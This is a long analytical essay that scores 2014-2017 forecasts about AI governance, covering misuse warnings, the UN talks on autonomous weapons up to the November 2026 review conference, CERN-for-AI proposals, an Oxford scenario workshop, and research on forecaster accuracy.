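In *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) examined what he called anticipatory failures, developments that people could have treated as plausible but mostly ignored. One was China's rise in AI. Another was deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. A 2005 collection of essays on the next 25 years of AI mentioned neural networks only in passing.

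He also listed deepfakes, fake videos generated automatically with a chosen person's face. The researchers who developed the methods had not publicly discussed this use, although Brundage thought they could have discovered it with a little effort. By 2017 Musk was talking about false news, and Etzioni's article described a fake video of Barack Obama. Both men had politics or impersonation in mind, but in 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it counted online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of women. In January 2026 British and EU regulators opened investigations over Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, because users were using it to undress people in photographs.

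Hardly anyone in the debate expected language models to be the main route to general AI. Altman came fairly close in 2015, when he wrote that "unsupervised learning", in which a program learns from data that nobody has labelled, was a weak point and probably critical to replicating human intelligence. Language models learn in much this way, by predicting the next piece of text. Eric Drexler published a long report on advanced AI in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's GPT-2, and later admitted in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* that the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. The computer scientist Aaronson said in *On being wrong about AI* that he changed his mind only during the pandemic. Progress had been almost entirely empirical, as he noted, so people who reasoned from theory had little chance of foreseeing it.

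On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper already existed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counted this as correct because the paper behind language models appeared in June 2017, but he admitted that he had "no idea" the big thing would be language models.

The warnings were also mainly about what a few laboratories might build, with little about what would happen once ordinary people used it every day. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users a year after its release and more than 800 million by October 2025. Etzioni came closest to foreseeing the consequences of everyday use, worrying about bots that people mistake for humans and about what a child might tell a talking toy. His disclosure rule resembles a duty now in EU law, and his rule against blaming the machine matches a Canadian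 tribunal's 2024 ruling on Air Canada's chatbot.

### The 2017 workshop on misuse

People foresaw criminal and hostile use of AI, but most of it came later than they expected. In 2016 Brundage and colleagues informally asked experts which subject most needed a workshop. Brundage's group considered international cooperation and cybersecurity, then chose deliberate misuse because so little useful work on it existed. In February 2017 Brundage and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brought together about three dozen specialists in fields such as machine learning, cybersecurity and counterterrorism.

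On the first day, the participants discussed threats, including drones adapted by terrorists and the automation of cybercrime, and tried to identify the most important. On the second day, they considered countermeasures and filled in a survey on which would be useful and practical. They agreed almost unanimously on some countermeasures and were deeply divided over others. When Brundage and his co-authors later circulated drafts to outside experts, they found that AI researchers would readily discuss misuse but were wary of anything that might restrict what they published.

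The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 20 February 2018, just too late to count as a prediction from 2014 to 2017. It covered risks over about the next five years, including automated hacking, personalised fraud and fake video. Fake video had spread before the report appeared, but serious automated hacking took longer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

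OpenAI soon acted on this kind of warning. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and studied the effects of each. Brundage, who took part in this work, reported that GPT-2's writing could deceive people and that software would struggle to detect it reliably. OpenAI published the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The warning had identified a real type of harm, but it was several years early when applied to GPT-2.

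## Treaties, international bodies and geopolitical scenarios

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, were the only use of AI with its own treaty talks from 2014 to 2017, so they offer the clearest test of predictions about international oversight. Governments began discussing them at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014 and were still doing so in November 2026. Proposals for broader bodies, such as a world laboratory for AI, never reached treaty negotiations. The verdicts below are new judgements.

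### What people expected of killer robots

The Future of Life Institute's July 2015 open letter predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years. Its example was armed quadcopters that hunt for people who match a description, and it excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human operators choose every target. The letter argued that low cost would lead to an arms race. Unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons would not need rare materials, so every significant military power could make them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and about 17,000 other people as signatories.

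The most optimistic forecast came a week later, in Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*. The writer had once thought campaigners for a ban were wasting their time, but was impressed that so many leading researchers had signed, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had dismissed other fears about AI. The writer expected this consensus to grow as the weapons came closer to reality, but left open what governments would ban and when.

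The technology journalist Evan Ackerman predicted that "we're not going to be able to prevent [killer robots] from existing", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. He thought robots might one day follow the rules on when to shoot at least as well as soldiers do, so the real task was to make them ethical. The philosopher Patrick Lin sympathised with a ban but found it hard to imagine, because any AI research could be used for war.

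The most careful forecast came from Crootof (2015), a law professor, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She disagreed with campaigners at Human Rights Watch, who had cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. She combined two historical studies of weapons bans into a list of twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, the weapon should be ineffective or easy to replace, armies should not already use it, and other states should be able to detect violations. The only condition autonomous weapons clearly met was that campaigners and the public cared about them.

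Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, since lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily serve much the same purpose. But autonomous weapons can operate where people would die or react too slowly. Crootof therefore compared them to crossbows and submarines, which earlier bans had failed to stop. She added that states might still regulate weapons they would not ban, as they had with nuclear weapons.

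### Twelve years of talks

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol. The subject had reached the members quickly. Crootof (2015) pointed out in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that the idea of a ban went from a campaigners' report to a meeting of more than eighty states in little over a year. She also found that nobody had produced a coherent legal definition of autonomy in weapons.

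The first three annual meetings were informal. Human Rights Watch (2016) expected a formal expert group to compel states to go beyond talk, and the convention's members created one in December 2016. According to *2017*, a review of the year by the coalition Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, some states then failed to pay their dues. The group's first meeting was postponed from April to August 2017 and then cancelled. When 91 states met for five days in November, the diplomat chairing the meeting responded to complaints about slow progress by saying that robots were "not taking over the world" (*Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017)).

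The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted states to agree to negotiate by the end of 2018 and to finish a treaty banning the weapons by the end of 2019. Steven Goose of Human Rights Watch called this "the kind of timeline we think this issue demands" (Common Dreams, 2017), wording that fits a proposal rather than a forecast. But the campaign did give a reason to expect success, pointing out in its *Report on Activities* (2018) that the convention's earlier expert groups had led to protocols.

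Expert talks had led to the laser ban in 1995, stricter landmine rules in 1996 and a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, but had failed to produce a protocol on anti-vehicle mines by 2006 or on cluster munitions by 2011. Three successes in five attempts gave some grounds for hope, and the 2003 protocol took only about two years from the creation of its expert group. Crootof's conditions were still a better guide than this record, because they reflected how autonomous weapons differed from the earlier ones.

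Some of those who warned about autonomous weapons did not ask for a ban. In August 2017 the heads of more than 100 robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN about the weapons. The Cipher Brief noted that the signatories asked states to find some form of protection but did not call for a treaty, and Crootof thought the omission was deliberate.

By the end of 2017, 22 countries wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) announced the following April that the list had grown to 26 and included China. But China supported a ban only on using the weapons, which would have left it free to develop and build them.

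In 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. A review conference in 2021 failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote. In December 2023 it passed one on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, but such resolutions are not binding. The expert group continued to draft possible elements of an agreement for the next review conference, in November 2026.

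### The review conference of November 2026

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, brought the conference a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covered the weapons. Israel also opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

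Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the last night of the talks. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules, so his account is not neutral, but it is the most detailed. Supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions.

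The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he told AFP the group should work out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states could regulate. The UN Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

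### Scoring the technical forecasts

The forecast that the weapons would be feasible within years came true. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that can attack without a link to its operator. Experts still dispute whether any of these drones chose its own target. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts, though ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) found no widespread use.

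This forecast was easier to make than it sounds. In 2015 navies already had Phalanx guns that could fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, and Israel had drones that circled until they detected a radar and then dived into it. Crootof counted autonomous weapons as already in use, and under a definition as broad as hers, the forecast was already true when it was made. The signatories deserve credit mainly for their example of a cheap quadcopter that hunts people, which was still some way off.

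The arms race forecast, which was conditional on a major military power pushing ahead with autonomous weapons, partly came true. In 2017 the analyst Paul Scharre wrote in Time that no major power had announced plans to build such weapons, though few had ruled them out. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon has not said how many of them could choose targets on their own, but most people would call this pushing ahead. Several armies now compete to give their drones more autonomy, though people still pilot most of them.

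Some sceptics expected no arms race in autonomous weapons because they thought a robot too crude to tell soldiers from civilians would also be easy to fool with decoys, and so of little use in battle. They overlooked radio jamming. Both sides in Ukraine have fitted drones with software that completes an attack on a target the pilot has already picked if jamming cuts the link. This takes little judgement, and jamming gives armies a strong reason to keep adding autonomy.

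The comparison with Kalashnikovs is too vague to score because the signatories gave no date by which autonomous weapons would be cheap and common. They also wrote that the weapons' arrival on the black market was only "a matter of time", which can't be proved wrong without a deadline.

### Scoring the diplomatic forecasts

| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Popular Science, 2015: a ban is inevitable | Too vague to score, with no date or definition |
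| Ackerman, 2015: nobody will be able to prevent autonomous armed robots | Came true |
| Crootof, 2015: the conditions for a successful ban are missing | Came true, with no ban after eleven years |
| Crootof, 2015: states may regulate what they will not prohibit | Too vague to score, because of "may" |
| Human Rights Watch, 2016: a formal expert group will compel states to go beyond talk | Did not come true |
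| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2017: a ban treaty by the end of 2019 | Did not come true, if it counts as a forecast |

The optimists paid too much attention to the number of supporters. Suppose that each of the convention's 128 members were 99 per cent likely to accept a binding text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would accept it is

$$0.99^{128} \approx 0.28$$

Real governments influence one another, so this isn't an estimate of the treaty's chances, but it explains how a very popular proposal can still fail. Between 2017 and 2026 the campaigners' count rose from 22 countries that wanted a ban to 98 that would at least consider a binding instrument, though the later count is looser, which exaggerates the growth. The added support didn't help while Russia and the United States objected. A forecaster would have done better to ignore the total and study the two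 or three least willing states.

The forecast could have turned out differently in another forum. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) drew lessons from earlier campaigns, including the one that led to the 1997 treaty against landmines. Canada and its allies negotiated that treaty outside the convention, and neither the United States nor Russia ever joined. Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty on AI weapons would now have to pursue it outside the convention too. They could probably get one that way, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

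### Proposals for a world AI project

Proposals for wider international bodies contained fewer predictions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom predicted that safety would suffer in a close race because each AI project would be tempted to neglect it, so he wanted rival projects to collaborate. He also proposed a "common good principle", under which anyone who developed superintelligence would have to do so for the benefit of all humanity.

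The developers did race, but nobody can observe how careful they would have been without a race. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. This policy would allow the behaviour Bostrom feared. Despite their rivalry, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour that summer and published the results.

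The 23 Asilomar principles came out of a Future of Life Institute conference in California in January 2017, and each had the support of at least 90 per cent of the participants. Under two of them, developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards" as they race to build AI, and countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Almost every principle contains the word "should", so there are hardly any predictions to score. The closest thing to a forecast was that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", which is very hard to prove false because it claims only a possibility.

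The most ambitious proposal was a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines too expensive for any one of them. The psychologist Gary Marcus called for one in a July 2017 newspaper article. He argued that university laboratories were too small for the big questions, and that companies, under pressure from quarterly results, tended to concentrate on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He was right about universities but wrong about companies, which within six years were spending billions of dollars on general-purpose models.

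Brundage noted that hardly anyone had worked out the CERN idea in detail or compared it with other international arrangements. The European Commission later adopted the slogan "CERN for AI" and in November 2025 launched RAISE, a pilot scheme to give scientists computing power, data and funding. RAISE started with about €107 million, less than a third of what the chips alone would cost for a training run the size of Meta's in 2024. None of the leading models of 2026 came from a joint public laboratory.

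Bostrom and Marcus both wanted countries to develop advanced AI together. Existing international bodies have much smaller jobs, such as assessing evidence and comparing ways to test models. Governments have mostly agreed to share information about what companies create, and even the Council of Europe's convention would not require its members to build anything together.

### The Oxford workshop of June 2017

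In scenario planning, planners describe several very different futures and ask whether their plans would work in each, without choosing the most likely one. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s, and supporters of the method credit it with helping the company through the oil crisis.

In June 2017 Brundage and his academic adviser, Lauren Keeler, applied the method to AI at a workshop in Oxford. Most of the 11 participants were white, male and expert in the subject. They started with a long list of uncertainties, looked for those that were important and that people could influence, and chose two.

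Brundage distinguished the question of whether countries and companies would cooperate or compete from securitisation, the extent to which governments treat AI as a matter of national security. Cooperation might mean a CERN for AI or more research across borders, and competition might mean secrecy and fights over talent. In a securitised world, governments might classify research, develop AI mainly for their armies and restrict exports. Brundage thought earlier discussions had sometimes confused competition with securitisation. Governments can cooperate on security, as they do in arms control, and companies can compete without any government treating their work as a threat.

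Small groups then described the four combinations.

| | Cooperative | Competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Securitised | "Collective Security" or "AI Arms Control": governments and big technology companies unite against malware and attacks by small groups | No name given: export controls, nationalisation, cyber-conflict and drone warfare |
| Not securitised | "Nice Happy-Clappy World": companies compete over products but cooperate on research | "The Market for AI": investors remain important and companies sell everything "as a service" |

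Choosing the two dimensions took so long that the groups produced only notes, without turning them into full stories.

### Which scenario resembles 2026

Export controls are the best evidence that governments have come to treat AI as a national security issue. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands limited exports of chipmaking machines, and China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In June 2026 the United States extended export controls to two of Anthropic's models.

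American policy on chip exports to China has been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, which suggests that the government does not regard the chips purely as a military danger.

The two largest AI powers mostly compete, but they also cooperate in some ways. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download. On balance, 2026 belongs in the securitised and competitive quarter of the grid. The participants never named that quarter, and their notes on it were partly right.

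| In the workshop's notes | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China, the United States and its allies as the main actors | Yes |
| Cyber-conflict and drone warfare | Yes |
| Export controls | Yes, on chips, equipment and two models |
| Travel controls | Partly: in 2025 Chinese officials reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States |
| Nationalisation | No leading developer is state-owned |
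| Strong surveillance and fewer rogue actors | No, since anyone can download capable models |

The predictions about nationalisation held up worst. At times, the participants assumed that more securitisation meant less privatisation. Bostrom had also thought a government might nationalise a project that it believed was close to superintelligence. The participants placed the obvious precedent, the Manhattan Project, on their grid.

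In 2026 private companies build the leading models, and governments treat them as a security matter. The US government does not own these companies, so it has had to rely on rules and contracts to influence them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

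The predicted association between securitisation and state ownership was wrong for the first decade, though it could still prove right if a government takes over an AI laboratory. One reason was already visible in 2017. In an article for Time, Scharre contrasted AI with stealth aircraft technology, which came out of secret defence laboratories. AI was coming from companies with civilian customers, so a government that wanted to securitise it had to start with technology those companies were developing.

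The real 2026 therefore combines two scenarios that the workshop kept separate. It has the export controls and drone warfare of the unnamed scenario, and the investors and subscription services of "The Market for AI". Companies also use open-source software to compete, as the group behind "The Market for AI" expected.

### A search for missing words

To see whether the workshop had raised anything new, Brundage looked for its themes in two influential documents, the White House's October 2016 report and Calo's 2017 primer on AI policy. Neither contained the word "terrorist" or any variant of it. "Crime" and related words appeared only in passages about AI in criminal justice and about war crimes by autonomous weapons. Both covered cybersecurity briefly. The White House report included some discussion of working with other countries, but little that would help anyone design a CERN for AI or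 an agreement on access to computing hardware.

A word search is a crude test, because writers can discuss military competition without mentioning terrorists. Brundage also chose the documents himself, though he doubted that other documents would have changed the result. The result is still striking, because six years after the White House report, the US government built much of its international AI policy around access to hardware.

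The omission could have been avoided. Since 2014 the Pentagon had been promoting its "Third Offset Strategy", which relied on AI and autonomy to keep the US military ahead of China and Russia. The Pentagon was therefore already treating AI as a security matter while the White House was holding workshops on it. In July 2017, a month after the Oxford meeting, China's State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition.

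### Why scenarios are weak evidence

The workshop's partial success is hard to score because the participants gave no probabilities and their four scenarios covered every possible outcome. AI had to end up either more or less securitised and either more or less competitive, so one scenario was bound to fit.

If the participants had given each scenario a 25 per cent chance, they would have scored 0.75 on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, whichever one happened. Someone who gave 70 per cent to the right scenario and 10 per cent to each of the others would have scored 0.12. The grid alone gives no way to tell a person with real foresight from one with none, and even which scenario happened depends on who is judging.

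The notes inside each quarter are more specific, but several end in question marks. Brundage also selected the published excerpts, and his dissertation did not appear until December 2019, when the trade conflict between the United States and China was well under way. Under the rules for inclusion, the notes don't count as public forecasts from 2017.

Brundage had hoped the exercise would make people less sure of their expectations. He asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average went from 58.75 to 58.59. With 11 people, only a very large change would have been meaningful. Some participants did report thinking differently, including one who "had a better appreciation for China".

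The day went better when judged by Brundage's stated aim of finding subjects for research. The participants listed ways for rival states to use trusted third parties, and cryptographic proofs that could show an AI system follows a rule without revealing its secrets. They also listed the question of where the world's computing hardware is made, five years before the first chip controls.

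## What scored forecasters show about accuracy and ways of reasoning

Unlike the Oxford scenarios, some forecasts from 2017 came with probabilities. About six months after the workshop, Brundage's *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) scored a set of AI predictions he had published in early 2017. Scored records like this are rare, and nearly all concern what AI would be able to do. They can show which habits of reasoning lead to accurate forecasts, but those habits may not work for predicting laws and treaties. Most of the scores below are published ones, and new calculations are labeled.

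### One researcher's forecasts for 2017

Seven of Brundage's eleven resolved forecasts appear below. The Atari forecasts concern a set of about fifty old video games that researchers used to compare learning programs.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.00 |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True | 0.01 |
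| Best median Atari score is three to five times a professional tester's | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| An AI matches a 2016 program's Atari score with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| An AI clearly beats the tester at one very hard Atari game | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| "Really impressive" progress in transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |

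Brundage reported a Brier score of 0.22. The eleven forecasts he listed, seven true and four false, give 0.21. Both scores are slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by always saying 50 per cent, but only because of two easy questions. He called the forecast about human-level AI a "freebie" and thought the AlphaGo one looked like another in retrospect. The remaining nine score 0.26.

He concluded that he did best on familiar subjects and where he could extrapolate numbers, and worst when he trusted a few optimistic experts or a field's "hotness". To forecast the median Atari score, he plotted past results, continued the line by eye and chose a range around it. The best system of 2017 reached 434 per cent of the tester's level, which was inside his range. He had relied on one expert's optimism for speech recognition, and on how fashionable the subject was for transfer learning,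 in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another.

The system behind the Atari successes used far more computing power than earlier ones, and the best result with comparable resources was 223 per cent. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist whom Brundage consulted, thought the three forecasts about score ranges had failed if only systems with comparable resources were considered. Marking those three as false would worsen the overall forecasting score to 0.30. But the forecasts set no limit on computing power, so the fair choice is to mark them as true.

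None of the eleven forecasts concerned oversight, but his mistake with bullish experts closely resembles one that *Popular Science* made in 2015, when it claimed that a ban on killer robots was inevitable. That forecast relied on the number of eminent researchers who had signed a letter, but those researchers had no vote at the United Nations.

### The crowd at Metaculus

One person's eleven forecasts are a small sample. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, reviewed its whole record on AI, which then had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or a date. It tested two ways of combining users' answers. The first took the median. The second gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result towards 0 or 100 per cent, because averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50 per cent.

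| Method | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of users | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The second measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), extends the Brier score to questions with a range of possible answers. After rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_0^1\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{o\le x\}\right)^2dx$$

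where *F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gives to an answer of *x* or less, *o* is the true answer, and the second term is 1 if *o* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. This amounts to asking "will the answer be *x* or less?" for every *x* and averaging the Brier scores.

A critic had called Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts "near chance", partly because they scored 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied mainly that some questions are simply uncertain. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70 per cent predictions come true 70 per cent of the time, should expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) for a prediction made with probability *p*, or 0.21 at 70 per cent. In Metaculus's simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

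That suggests the forecasters weren't just guessing, but it is easy to do better than someone who knows nothing. If only a fifth of the questions had resolved as "yes", someone who said "20 per cent" every time would have scored 0.16 and beaten both methods. The 64 questions also covered AI laws and export bans as well as benchmarks and company news, and Metaculus gave one score for them all. A crowd could have earned that score by predicting benchmarks well and legislation badly, or the reverse.

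### Foxes, hedgehogs and superforecasters

The best evidence on ways of reasoning comes from political forecasting, which is closer to oversight than any AI benchmark because it involves predicting what governments will do. Between 1987 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from various experts. According to a review by Kokotajlo (2019), *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, many of the experts did worse than chance, and all did worse than simple rules such as assuming the existing trend will continue.

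Tetlock found that the least accurate experts were "hedgehogs", who know one big thing, apply it everywhere and are confident in their forecasts. The most accurate were "foxes", who combine many small pieces of knowledge and distrust grand theories. Among the people who predicted AI oversight, Stephen Downes reasoned like a hedgehog, concluding from the single idea of automation that much government regulation would become unnecessary. Rebecca Crootof reasoned like a fox, weighing twelve separate conditions before concluding that a ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely. Crootof was right and Downes was wrong, but two hand-picked cases only illustrate Tetlock's finding.

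From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. A typical question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Each year the project labelled its most accurate 2 per cent of forecasters "superforecasters", and about 70 per cent of them kept that status the following year, more than luck alone would produce.

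The project also gave about an hour of training to randomly chosen volunteers, who forecast more accurately than the rest in all four years. When trained volunteers explained their forecasts, the use of comparison classes, or sets of similar past cases, was the only principle they had learned that was significantly associated with accuracy. Tetlock advises starting with the base rate from such a class and then adjusting it for the details of the case.

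The talks on autonomous weapons show why adjusting the base rate matters. The base rate from the convention's earlier protocols slightly favoured a treaty, but a forecaster had to lower that estimate a lot because powerful armies wanted these weapons and any one member could block an agreement.

Kokotajlo warned that most of the tournament's questions were about events less than a year away. Political events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead, and much less so at five or ten. Many oversight predictions from 2014 to 2017 were about events further away than that or had no deadline.

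### Do superforecasters beat experts?

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, found that the evidence did not support the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30 per cent. The winning method statistically combined forecasts from a much wider group of volunteers. When the volunteers and the analysts both used prediction markets, they did about equally well. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the volunteers' forecasting project, has since said that it has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts in the study behind the claim.

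The review found only one study comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that study, which was unpublished, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3 per cent. The review also suggested, with 40 per cent confidence, that expertise might matter more in a technical field such as machine learning.

From June to October 2022, a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

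On AI, however, the groups differed. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
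| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four events happened, although the experts' probabilities add up to only about one expected success and the superforecasters' to 0.4. Some unlikely events happen even when forecasters are careful, but these probabilities implied far fewer than four. Rapid progress in language models was behind all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four separate errors.

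The superforecasters did better on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, though both groups' forecasts were at least thirty times too high. They expected less change than the experts did in both green technology and AI, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate about AI, so two groups can be equally accurate overall even when each does worse in a different field.

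Neither kind of individual forecaster beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that changed slowly.

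The Arb review had stated 95 per cent confidence that good forecasters beat simple models. The choice of questions may explain the difference. The organisers of the earlier tournament had picked questions with a sensible answer between 10 and 90 per cent, which excludes the easy cases where predicting no change does best.

Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. A good record of predicting next year's benchmarks therefore can't show whether Nick Bostrom or Andrew Ng is right about superintelligence. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

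The resolved questions covered weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI progress, but not AI law, so the result gives no reason to trust superforecasters more or less than lawyers on whether a parliament will pass a bill.

AI models can now make such forecasts too. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had lower Brier scores than the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says AI forecasters are close to the best humans and improving rapidly. AI forecasters could make it much cheaper to collect scored forecasts on hundreds of narrow questions about oversight, which hardly anyone did in 2016.

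### Famous predictions and their methods

From May 2014, forecasters could consult *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively, excluding predicted dates after 2100. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction.

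One explanation, from earlier research on expertise, is that experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. People who forecast AI oversight can get feedback sooner, because parliaments accept or reject bills every year, but few of them recorded forecasts precise enough to check.

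Armstrong and colleagues then studied some well-known predictions in detail. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, suggested that ten people could make a "significant advance" in one summer on problems such as language. It came from leading experts who had divided the problem sensibly into parts, but it was badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade, and he was largely right. He had noticed a recurring pattern of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. A reader in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the experts over Dreyfus, so credentials would have been a poor guide.

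Dreyfus used what forecasters call the outside view, treating the present case as one of a group of similar cases. But he took it too far when he suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits, because a pattern of disappointment can end, and its past regularity doesn't show when it will.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on trends. In 1999 he made many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements for nine volunteers to assess. The volunteers rated statements true or weakly true in 42 per cent of their assessments, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for such specific claims. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model, in which computing power keeps growing exponentially, deserved more attention than his personal judgement. His predictions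 for 2019 did much worse, with false ones outnumbering true ones by almost three to one.

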